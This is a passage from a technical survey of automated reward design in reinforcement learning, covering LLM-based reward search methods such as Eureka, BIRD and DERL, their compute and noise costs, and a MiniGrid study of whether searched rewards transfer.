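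return the best candidate found
```

The inner loop is still ordinary reinforcement learning. The language model reads the environment's source code to find which variables a reward can use, such as the positions of the gripper and the button. Researchers first remove any built-in reward so that the model can't copy it. The model's weights don't change during the search, so its only information about earlier candidates comes from the prompt.

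*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a round on a button-press task from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. PPO then trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The search kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, including those for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. The model used this record to write a revised version.

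The same model generated all eight rewards from the same prompt, but their results ranged from failure to near-success. Telling them apart took eight million training steps.

The training statistics matter because a score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. If the reaching term climbs to its maximum early on while the pressing term stays at zero, the arm has probably learned to hover next to the button, and the model can increase the reward for pressing.

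### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loop. It used GPT-4 to generate 16 candidates per round, with five rounds per run and five independent runs, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Testing this many was practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and speeds up policy learning by as much as a thousand times.

The Eureka paper compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, using 29 tasks and ten kinds of simulated robot. It reports that Eureka's rewards beat the human ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine general robot tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

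The human rewards had an advantage because the learning settings had been tuned for them, but Eureka could try 400 candidates and keep the one that scored best on the measure used for the comparison. Eureka's rewards were worse than the human ones on average in the first round and overtook them only in later rounds, so the result is evidence for the search as a whole and not for GPT-4's first attempts.

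Ma and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Writing 32 candidates in a single round worked less well than writing 16 in each of two rounds. Removing the statistics for each term lowered the average normalised score on the general robot tasks by 28.6%.

One of their examples is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version mistakenly rewarded a larger distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. The revised version rewarded closeness and made the orientation term steeper. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which is the kind of change that a gradient can't make.

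When Eureka's search started from the human reward, it found a better reward than either the human one or the one it found without it, on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. This fits what Booth and colleagues saw when experts designed rewards by hand.

In the most difficult demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. A policy trained with this reward in two stages, first on random orientations and then on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It completed many spins in a row, while policies that skipped either stage couldn't complete one.

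### Populations and search trees

Eureka keeps only the best candidate from each round, so it discards a reward that has one excellent term and one harmful term. Hazra and colleagues instead keep a population of rewards, divided into 13 groups that occasionally exchange members. The language model either changes one term of a reward or combines the best terms of two. A new reward joins its group only if its score is at least the group's average.

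Their other addition is to let people supply the score. Ten evaluators per generation each compared 20 pairs of video clips, and the Elo system used to rate chess players turned their choices into ratings. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka needs someone to write a good measure of success, and that anyone who can do that could write a good reward just as easily. This is plausible for driving, where good behaviour is hard to define, but less convincing for opening a door, because a program can easily check whether the door is open, yet a reward based only on that check gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from.

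Hazra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, using seven generations of 16 rewards. New evaluators compared the best policies. In driving, the method's policy scored 1575, close to a human driver (1586) and ahead of Eureka with human feedback (1499) and an expert-written reward (1397). The method came first in the other two tasks. Each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, or about 5,600 processor-hours for one search, so they ran only two random seeds.

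*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises candidate rewards as a tree and uses a version of UCT, the method that guided planning in the Atari games, to choose which one to develop further. Each node is a reward with its score and training statistics. Early candidates on hard tasks often all score near zero, so the selection rule also uses the language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. To develop a reward, the model can change its structure, adjust its weights, reuse terms from high-scoring rewards, reason over all of its ancestors in the tree, or write a deliberately different one.

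Gao and colleagues tested their method on ten two-handed tasks with 512 candidates each. They report a clear lead over Eureka and over the automatic version of Hazra and colleagues' method, which replaces human judgements with a computed score. On seven other robot tasks with 80 candidates each, they normalise scores so that 0 means no better than learning from the objective reward and 1 means as good as the human reward.

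In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reran Eureka and RF-Agent with a newer language model. Their own method, MLREF, stores individual reward terms in a pool, reuses those that worked, and returns to the previous pool after a bad round. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, leaves out one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

| Language model | Method | Average over 7 tasks | Without the cabinet |
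|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the human reward barely works there. Policies trained on it open the cabinet 11% of the time, compared with 4% for the objective reward. The normalised score divides by that difference of 0.07, so a success rate of 79% becomes a score of almost 11. Without the cabinet, RF-Agent has a large lead only with the weakest language model, and in the rerun Eureka comes first. On the two-handed tasks in the rerun, the average success rate was 0.708 for MLREF, 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent.

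The choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced their model with the older GPT-4o, MLREF's performance on three test tasks fell to 41% of its original level. Removing any part of the method reduced performance less.

### BIRD: the same budget for every method

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the papers use different language models, training settings and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 tasks from Meta-World, MuJoCo, Assistax (robots that help with personal care, such as feeding) and HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, usually for a million steps per policy.

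Besides Eureka, RF-Agent and the automatic version of Hazra and colleagues' method, they tested:

- R*, which swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers
- RDA, which never sees a score and instead has a vision-language model, one that can interpret images, judge frames from each policy's behaviour
- CARD, which writes one reward per round and skips training if the reward fails to rank successful behaviour above failures.

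Hazra and colleagues' method did best on three of the four sets and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than one would expect from the difference in training.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

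- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own guiding reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- scoring candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

More elaborate ideas, such as larger populations, showed no clear benefit, and neither did many of the researchers' own proposals. An idea that helps in one method on one set of tasks often does not help elsewhere.

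Further rounds also brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test, they gave Eureka 16 candidates per task, split into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made no real difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder ones, the single round did worst, so feedback does help where the first attempts fail.

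They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the human-written one supplied with the environment, using a distance that ignores shaping rewards. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the searches found better rewards, but these moved slightly away from the human-written one, and being closer to it didn't predict a better score.

To see how far simple choices could go, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

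- The language model describes its idea before writing the code.
- The search tests the policy from its best point under its own reward.
- The vision-language judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge also sees the numerical state of the simulation.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A second version, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the environment's own reward instead of the judge's assessment. ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second over all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers left out every task used during development. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices is enough to beat earlier methods, and they expect further search to do much better.

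### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the policy had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural the movement looked.

On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the environment's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Most of the nine flail their limbs wildly, and the searches didn't reject them because this behaviour scored highly on the measure they used. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. The fault is therefore in the environment's reward, and a better search would exploit it more thoroughly.

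In an Assistax task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A viewer can't see force in a video. The raters' judgements of task completion agreed well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (a rank correlation of 0.78) but poorly on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26).

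This also limits methods like RDA and ERA-U, which rely on a model's judgement of images. For poor and middling policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's. For good policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people, so the signal becomes less reliable when the search has to choose between good candidates.

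The study had only two raters, both involved in the project, so it can't measure how common such behaviour is. Its main finding doesn't need many raters, though, since few people would describe hopping backwards as walking. Ma and colleagues had already shown a partial remedy in 2023. A person described what was wrong with a running humanoid's gait, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the resulting policy to the one from the automatic search, although it ran a little slower.

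### An agent that reads the whole record

Even with a good objective, a search can waste much of its training. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined 684 candidate rewards from a tree search like RF-Agent's on seven two-handed tasks, and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. A training run on these tasks takes about an hour on average, so those candidates took roughly 500 hours to train. Their scores still influenced which branch the search explored next, but their code and training statistics never reached the language model, so it had no evidence of why those rewards had failed.

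Li and colleagues' alternative, ARBO, gives this record to a language-model agent that can open files and run commands. The agent chooses what to read, including old failures and error messages, keeps notes on its conclusions, and then writes the next batch. It can't train policies or change recorded scores. It follows a fixed schedule, trying new ideas for five rounds, then refining the best reward, and returning to new ideas after 20 rounds without improvement.

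With 128 candidates per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918 on ten two-handed tasks. Li and colleagues report this as a 29.9% gain over the average of five other methods; the gain over the best of them, Eureka at 0.792, is 16%. After 64 candidates, ARBO already beat every other method's final result in each of three difficulty groups. For all the methods, these figures are the highest of many scores from single training runs, so they probably overstate how well a newly trained policy would do.

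On a simulated power grid, ARBO scored 192.8% above the other methods' average, and most of those methods couldn't keep the grid running through any of the 16 test scenarios. In traffic control, where the agent gets informative feedback at every step, all the methods ended up at nearly the same level, and ARBO did slightly worse than the others' average. Reading the record seems to help most when candidates fail and it's hard to tell why from the score.

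ARBO requires more work from the language model than Eureka does. For each candidate reward function, ARBO's agent reads about 177,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 22,000, while Eureka reads and writes about 4,000 each. The extra work can be worthwhile, since the alternative is an hour of wasted training. However, ARBO needs a capable model. It gained almost nothing with the only model that did no step-by-step reasoning.

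In this comparison, Eureka came first of the five older methods and Hazra and colleagues' method came fourth, although it was the strongest in BIRD. The ranking depends on the tasks and the language model, so published results don't reliably predict which method will do best on a new problem.

### What the model's knowledge replaces

The language model chooses a reward's variables and form from a task description and source code. In earlier searches, people mostly had to choose these before the search started. The model's first guesses are also much better, so the search needs fewer candidates. The searches in BIRD found useful rewards with 40 candidates each, compared with 54,000 in the much simpler Boxes world and 1,000 in AutoRL.

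Some of this knowledge may be memorised, since most of the test environments are public and a model may have seen their rewards during training. The BIRD researchers acknowledge this possibility. Ma and colleagues had less reason to worry, because their two sets of tasks were released around or after GPT-4's training data cutoff.

A language model's knowledge doesn't replace training runs, and Gao and colleagues say their method doesn't reduce the need for repeated training. Checking rewards before training hasn't removed that need either. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers tested whether each new reward function gave more reward to an expert's behaviour than to random movement. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, although many of them must have differed widely in quality, as the eight button-press rewards did. On HumanoidBench, one search of 40 policies took about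 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

A language model that writes reward functions still needs a score for them. Someone has to write a measure of success, or people or another model have to watch the results. With fewer candidates, each score also has more influence on the search, because the language model bases its next attempts on it.

In some tasks, a language model may be able to write a good enough policy directly, making the reward search unnecessary. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes PromptPO, in which a language model writes the policy as a program and revises it based on the reward the program earns. Testing a candidate takes a few episodes instead of a million training steps. On several Meta-World tasks, this method needed significantly less experience than standard reinforcement learning. Searching for a reward is more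 likely to be worth the extra training for skills with no obvious program, such as spinning a pen with five fingers, than for skills simple enough to describe in code, such as pressing a button.

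## Why reward search has mostly stayed with small tasks

Language models have cut the number of candidate rewards in a search from thousands to dozens, but most searches still train an agent on each one. They also mostly use grids, games and simulated robots, which a computer can run millions of times at little cost. The argument that reward search can't go much further has five premises:

1. Every candidate reward needs its own training run.
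2. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters.
3. Training results vary by chance, so each candidate needs several runs.
4. Methods that avoid these costs need something else, such as an explicit model, a learner that a program can differentiate, or a ready-made family of rewards.
5. The designer must be able to measure the objective.

Some of these problems arise in automating any part of reinforcement learning. Refaei Afshar and colleagues list differences between random seeds and the computation needed for repeated full training among the practical obstacles. The searches in Othello, 25 Atari games and Capture the Flag show that reward search can work beyond small tasks, but they don't show how much of a burden each premise still places on a designer.

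### What a search costs

For a plain nested search, the amount of experience is

```
total steps  =  candidates × seeds × environments × steps per run
```

In the Boxes world, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward tables. If every table got 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps, each in a randomly drawn environment, the search took 54,000 × 200 × 10,000 steps, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹. That total is for one setting of the learner, and each additional learning rate or exploration rate tested adds the same number of steps.

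*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* searched for reward functions in MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks with keys, doors and boxes. It tested 240 candidates on two tasks with three seeds each, and retested the best six in another 120 runs. The 1,560 runs took about 2 million steps each, or about 3.1 × 10⁹ steps in total.

| Search | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Steps per run | Total steps |
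|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, constant condition (2010) | 54,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| AutoRL for robot navigation (2019) | 1,000 | 1 | 5 million | 5 × 10⁹ |
| MiniGrid (2026) | 240 | 6, plus retests | 2 million | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| BIRD, one method on one task (2026) | 40 | 1 | usually 1 million | 4 × 10⁷ |

By this count, the search in a grid of 36 squares was the largest of the four. The count is misleading because steps differ so much in the computation or time they take. A Q-learner in the Boxes world changes one entry in a table at each step. If that takes about a hundred arithmetic operations, the whole search takes about 10¹³ operations, which a single modern processor core can do within hours. A step in MiniGrid takes more computation because it involves a neural network, but the whole search still needed only about $22 of rented computing, or $7 per billion steps. A physical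 robot that acts five times a second would need about 20 years to take as many steps as the MiniGrid search.

The total compute for a search therefore depends on both the number of steps and the compute each step takes. For a large neural network, a few dozen training runs can take far more compute than testing all 54,000 candidates in the Boxes world.

### Searching for rewards to train language models

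*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward search in which each training run takes a lot of compute. The method, DERL, uses two language models. The *proposer*, with half a billion parameters, writes a reward as a short formula. The *inner policy*, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, learns to solve tasks under that reward.

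The formula combines four ready-made measurements, called primitives. In one set of tasks, the inner policy acts in a text-based world. There g₁ is 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ are its average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A simple rule gives each step its score by checking whether the action matches the label the policy put on it, such as exploring or planning. One formula from the search was

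```
reward  =  g₁ + g₂ · (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3
```

Suppose the policy completes a task in six steps, with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The primitives are then 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

Each round of the outer loop has four stages:

1. The proposer writes eight formulas.
2. Each formula trains its own inner policy on 80% of the training tasks.
3. The program measures each policy's success rate v on the remaining 20%.
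4. The proposer's weights change so that formulas with above-average success rates become more likely.

The size of the change in the last stage depends on

```
A_i  =  (v_i − mean of all eight) / (standard deviation of all eight)
```

The inner policy learns by the same rule, using eight attempts at one task instead of eight formulas. The rule is an ordinary policy gradient, so the program doesn't differentiate through the inner training. It also needs no explicit model. Unlike the language model in Eureka, DERL's proposer stores what it has learned in its weights.

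In the first round of one search, four formulas led to success rates between 0.85 and 0.90, and the other four to 0.02 or less. The working formulas therefore each got an A of about +1, and the others about −1. Some of the failed formulas had unbalanced brackets, and one gave no positive reward for success. By the fourth round, the average success rate had risen from 0.44 to 0.87, mostly because the proposer had stopped writing formulas that failed.

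Cheng and colleagues tested DERL in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, which has elementary-school science tasks. They compared it with a reward for success alone, the plain average of the primitives, and RLVMR, an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for reasoning steps. DERL-base starts every inner policy from the same original model. DERL-full divides training into rounds and starts each round from the best policy of the last. The table gives success rates in per cent:

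| Test tasks | Success only | Average of primitives | RLVMR | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld: new variants | 71.1 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld: new task types | 29.7 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld: familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld: new variants | 13.7 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
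| ScienceWorld: new task types | 10.9 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

DERL-base's clearest gain in ALFWorld is on new task types, where it more than doubled the success rate of the averaged primitives. On familiar tasks, DERL-base and the averaged primitives performed similarly, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, DERL-full succeeded on 98.2% of familiar tasks, far more than DERL-base's 47.7%, but the two were almost equal on new task types, so the improvement is largely confined to the kinds of task DERL-full trained on.

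The gains in mathematics were smaller, because checking the final answer already gives a reliable reward. Cheng and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. The primitives checked whether the answer was correct, whether it was in the required box, whether the solution had numbered steps, and whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text. When the policy was trained on both sets, averaging the primitives raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.6% to 86.5% but lowered it on MATH from 58.8% to 55.8%, apparently because the policy learned formatting at the expense of reasoning. DERL-base reached 87.0% on GSM8K and 60.2% on MATH.

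Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer helps by giving three kinds of search the same formulas to choose from and the same number of inner runs on GSM8K. The final policies scored 79.2% with DERL, 77.2% with GPT-4o as a proposer whose weights stayed fixed, and 76.5% with random formulas. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 75.8%. GPT-4o received only the previous round's formulas and scores, so a newer model with the full record might have done better.

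A DERL-base search has 5 to 16 rounds of eight inner runs each, or 40 to 128 inner runs in total. The eight runs in a round together take about 7 to 9 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations in mathematics, 7 × 10¹⁹ in ALFWorld and 1.9 × 10²⁰ in ScienceWorld. The whole ALFWorld search takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about a hundred million times the estimate for the Boxes world. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the same search with an inner policy a hundred times larger would take about 10²³ operations.

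DERL's final policies got no more training than the competing policies, but that comparison leaves out the computation used in the search. The equal-budget test compares ways of searching, so it doesn't show whether the same computation would have achieved more in another use, such as training a larger policy on success alone. DERL is therefore good evidence that better rewards exist for these models (weak mitigation), but not that finding them is worth the computation (strong mitigation).

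### Testing candidates without a full run for each

Plain nested search needs a separate training run for every candidate reward. Methods that change the reward during an agent's lifetime have avoided this since 2010. For rewards written as programs, the main alternative is to start many runs and continue only the promising ones.

ORSO, the bandit method of Zhang and colleagues, divides an ordinary training run into 100 blocks and chooses after each block which candidate reward function to train with next. Their largest test had 96 candidates and a budget of 15 ordinary runs, or 1,500 blocks. Giving each candidate one block uses 6.4% of that budget, while dividing the budget equally would give each about 16 blocks, less than a sixth of an ordinary run.

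How the program divides the training blocks matters more when there are many candidates. With up to 16, even simple rules, such as testing every candidate briefly and then committing to the leader, did much better than fully training each candidate in turn. With 48 or 96, the rules that committed early did not beat the human-written reward on average, because a lucky start could decide which candidate was chosen. Dividing the blocks equally left too little training for the best candidate. The rule that gives less training to candidates that fall behind, without dropping them permanently, consistently found an effective reward.

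ORSO's eightfold saving in graphics processors is based on an estimate of how long each method takes to match the human-written rewards. That is a large saving for a small laboratory, but each step still takes the same amount of computation.

A *warm start* saves computation in another way, by continuing from an agent that has already learned something. DERL was run without a warm start (DERL-base) and with one (DERL-full). In ALFWorld, DERL-base used 128 inner runs of 40 epochs, or passes through the training tasks, for a total of 5,120 epochs. DERL-full used 80 runs of 10 epochs, for a total of 800. In ScienceWorld, the totals were 3,200 for DERL-base and 792 for DERL-full. DERL-full also did better in five of the six rows of the table.

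As in Capture the Flag, a good score after a warm start may come from the inherited policy rather than the reward. Cheng and colleagues therefore discarded the policies from the search and trained a new one under the winning rewards, in their original order. The search thus produces a schedule of rewards for successive stages of learning, and the final test measures how well that schedule trains a policy from scratch.

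Fast simulators make each step faster. ORSO's experiments ran in Isaac Gym, as Eureka's did, and Zhang and colleagues say that such a search can now run on a single desktop computer. This helps with robots whose physics can be simulated accurately. It would help much less in DERL, where training the inner policies takes most of the computation.

Early methods were limited by having to train an agent fully for every candidate reward function. Most searches still require some training for each candidate, and the computation this takes now depends mainly on the size of the agent and the speed of the simulator.

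### Parameters and noise

When a search tries every combination of a fixed list of values, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A reward with 12 parameters and five possible values for each has 244 million combinations, but the MiniGrid search found useful rewards among 240 candidates. Half of these were random draws, and the best random draw did about as well on the two training tasks as the best reward from an evolutionary method.

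*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* offers an untested explanation. Perhaps only four yes-or-no choices mattered much: whether picking things up earns positive reward, whether opening things does, and whether each of these rewards can recur within an episode. A random draw gets all four right with probability 1/16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such rewards, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 2,300. If so, the difficulty of a search depends on how many choices affect the result, and adding parameters that hardly matter makes it only slightly harder.

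Gradient methods don't need a list of candidate rewards, as the neural network that computed rewards for the Atari planner showed. The second premise was therefore a limit of exhaustive search. A weaker version still applies when success requires many particular choices at once, because random draws then almost never include a reward that works.

Noise is harder to avoid. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds, and suppose that two candidates differ by δ in their true average score. If each gets n runs, the measured difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For δ to be at least twice that,

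```
n  ≥  8 σ² / δ²
```

On one MiniGrid task, the reward that the evolutionary method selected produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.187. Distinguishing this reward from an equally noisy one that scores 0.05 higher on average would take about 112 runs of each. The search gave each candidate only three runs per task. All three of the evolutionary method's finalists scored lower when retested on new seeds.

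In DERL, the proposer happened to generate the same formula three times in one round, and the resulting policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Three results allow only a rough estimate of σ, about 0.009. If σ is about that size, one run is enough to tell a formula that works from one that fails, but distinguishing formulas that differ by 0.01 takes about seven runs of each. Using seven runs for every candidate would increase the ALFWorld search from 128 inner runs to nearly 900.

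Designers usually handle noise by testing all candidates roughly and repeating the runs only for the finalists. In MiniGrid, the retests took 120 of the 1,560 runs, or 8%. Retesting protects the designer from choosing a reward that scored well by chance, but it can't recover a good one that scored badly by chance in the first test. Noise still limits reward search, mainly when the designer wants the best of several good rewards and each run takes a lot of compute.

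### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Even an expensive search can be worthwhile if enough agents use the result:

```
cost per use  =  (cost of the search) / (number of uses)  +  cost of one training run
```

In ALFWorld, DERL-base's search took 5,120 epochs, and training the final policy took another 100. That makes 5,220 epochs if only one policy uses the reward, but an average of about 202 per policy if 50 do. Cheng and colleagues suggest searching with a small inner policy and then using the reward to train a large one, but they haven't tested this.

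The strongest evidence for spreading a search's computation over many tasks comes from research on learning rules. People usually write these rules by hand, as they did the Q-learning update. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead used a program to discover a rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Although the rule was trained only in toy environments, agents that used it learned to play Atari games at a non-trivial level.

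DiscoRL, a system built by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), extended this to a much larger scale. It replaces the learning rule with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Many agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The program then differentiates through their updates to find how changing the meta-network would have improved their performance. This is a meta-gradient like the one Zheng and colleagues used to learn rewards over many lifetimes, except that the outer loop changes the learning rule, not the reward.

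At first the meta-network is random, so the agents learn nothing useful from it. After training on 57 Atari games, the discovered rule worked unchanged in two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues then added those collections to the training set, for 103 environments in total, and tested the new rule in other games, including NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or compete with the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

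In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the version of the rule trained on Atari took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. That is about a third as many steps as the Boxes search, although each step involved a network that reads screen images. The version trained on 103 environments occupied 2,048 cores of Google's specialised processors for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Google DeepMind has published the finished rule, so other researchers can use it to train agents without repeating the search. If a thousand projects used it, each one's share of that computation would be about 123 core-hours.

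Gaspard tried the same procedure with far less computation. He trained a rule on 16 artificial games whose behaviour came from random neural networks, for 225 million steps and about 616 GPU hours. New agents did better with this rule than with an untrained one on all 26 test games. But on the six games that people had designed, they did worse on average than DQN, a standard version of Q-learning with a neural network. It is unclear from one attempt whether the cause was too little training or too narrow a set of games, but the result suggests that a small amount of computation is not enough to match rules that people have already refined.

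His tests also show that a rule with a broad training set isn't always the best choice. He ran the published DiscoRL rule with small networks, short lists of numbers as input instead of images, and 4 million training steps. It beat DQN on two of the six games and lost on the other four. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it averaged 94, compared with 188 for DQN.

DiscoRL shows that nested optimisation can work at a large scale, but it searches for a rule for learning from success and failure, which is easier to reuse than a reward. Such a rule can apply in any game, whereas a reward for turning a pen would not help train a robot to walk. A designer can spread the computation for a reward search over many agents that do the same task, or over closely related tasks, but probably not over 103 unrelated environments.

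### What the designer still has to supply

The fourth premise is still true, but designers now have more choice about what to supply. Computing a meta-gradient requires access to the agent's learning process and a lot of memory to trace its updates. Oh and colleagues needed several engineering techniques to make this practical for hundreds of agents, such as recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. DERL avoids both the gradient through learning and the explicit model, but it needs primitives. Three of the four primitives used for its agents rely on step scores that people had already devised.

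The primitives don't have to be perfect. On GSM8K, removing any one of the three additional primitives lowered the score by at most 1.3 percentage points. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the primitive for correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. But a formula can't reward something that none of its primitives measures. A language model that writes free-form code isn't limited to a fixed list of primitives, and ORSO can choose among rewards from any source, though it can't do better than the best one it receives.

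Every shortcut still needs an objective the designer can measure. All of DERL's tasks have an automatic check for success, and ORSO needs a task reward to compare its candidates. Zhang and colleagues give making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait as an example of a goal that is hard to write down. They suggest learning the measure from people's preferences or having a vision-language model judge the behaviour. Either approach makes the search possible, but the result then depends on how good the learned measure or the model's judgement is.

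A measurable objective must also give different scores to at least some candidates. If all eight formulas in a round of DERL lead to the same success rate, the proposer gets no information about which is better. Before the MiniGrid search, the experimenter required at least one ordinary agent to have some success on each training task. If no agent ever succeeds on a harder task, the designer has to find an easier version first or choose an objective that gives credit for partial progress.

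## Whether a reward found by search holds up elsewhere

A designer can spread the computation for a search over many later agents only if the reward it finds still works for them. The outer loop keeps the reward that scored best with one learner, in one set of environments, on one measure. That reward may have scored well by luck, or because of features of the learner or the tasks that change later. A later agent may also find a way to collect the reward without doing what the designer wants.

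In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the MiniGrid study from November 2026, Metoyer tested whether two rewards found by search had done well by luck, whether they transferred, and whether an agent could exploit them. The search protocol and the main final tests were public before the search produced any results, so Metoyer could not choose favourable tests afterwards.

### Four drives and two searches

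Metoyer's rewards imitate bodily needs such as hunger. The agent has four needs, which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box (opening it, for example). Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. At each step it changes as follows:

```
h_k  ←  h_k + g_k − s_k e_k          (kept between 0 and 1)
V    =  Σ_k w_k h_k²
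guiding reward  =  task reward  +  V before the step  −  V after the step
```

Here e_k is 1 if event k has just happened and 0 otherwise. Each need has a refill rate g, a relief s and a weight w, so the reward has twelve parameters. In one of the rewards Metoyer selected, the need for picking things up has a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup lowers the need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. Later pickups in the same episode give no reward, because the need is already at zero.

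The inner loop trained agents with PPO on two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In UnlockPickup, it unlocks a door and picks up an object. The objective reward was the area under the learning curve, calculated as the average of 98 success rates recorded during training, so agents that learn early score higher than agents that reach the same level late. Each candidate's score was the average over three seeds on each task.

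Metoyer drew 120 candidates at random and generated another 120 with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary method for continuous parameters. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes one generation:

1. Draw λ candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, x = m + σ · N(0, C), where m is its centre, σ its overall width and C its shape.
2. Score the candidates and rank them.
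3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, usually the better half, with the most weight on the top one.
4. Adjust C to stretch the distribution in the directions where good candidates lay.
5. Increase σ if recent moves of m point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

For example, if good rewards tend to put high weights on both pickups and toggles, C adapts so that those two weights vary together. Metoyer ran the method for 12 generations of ten candidates each.

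### Luck in selection

Metoyer retrained agents with the best three candidates from each method, using ten new seeds per task:

| Method | Candidate | Score in the search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 57 (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
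| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

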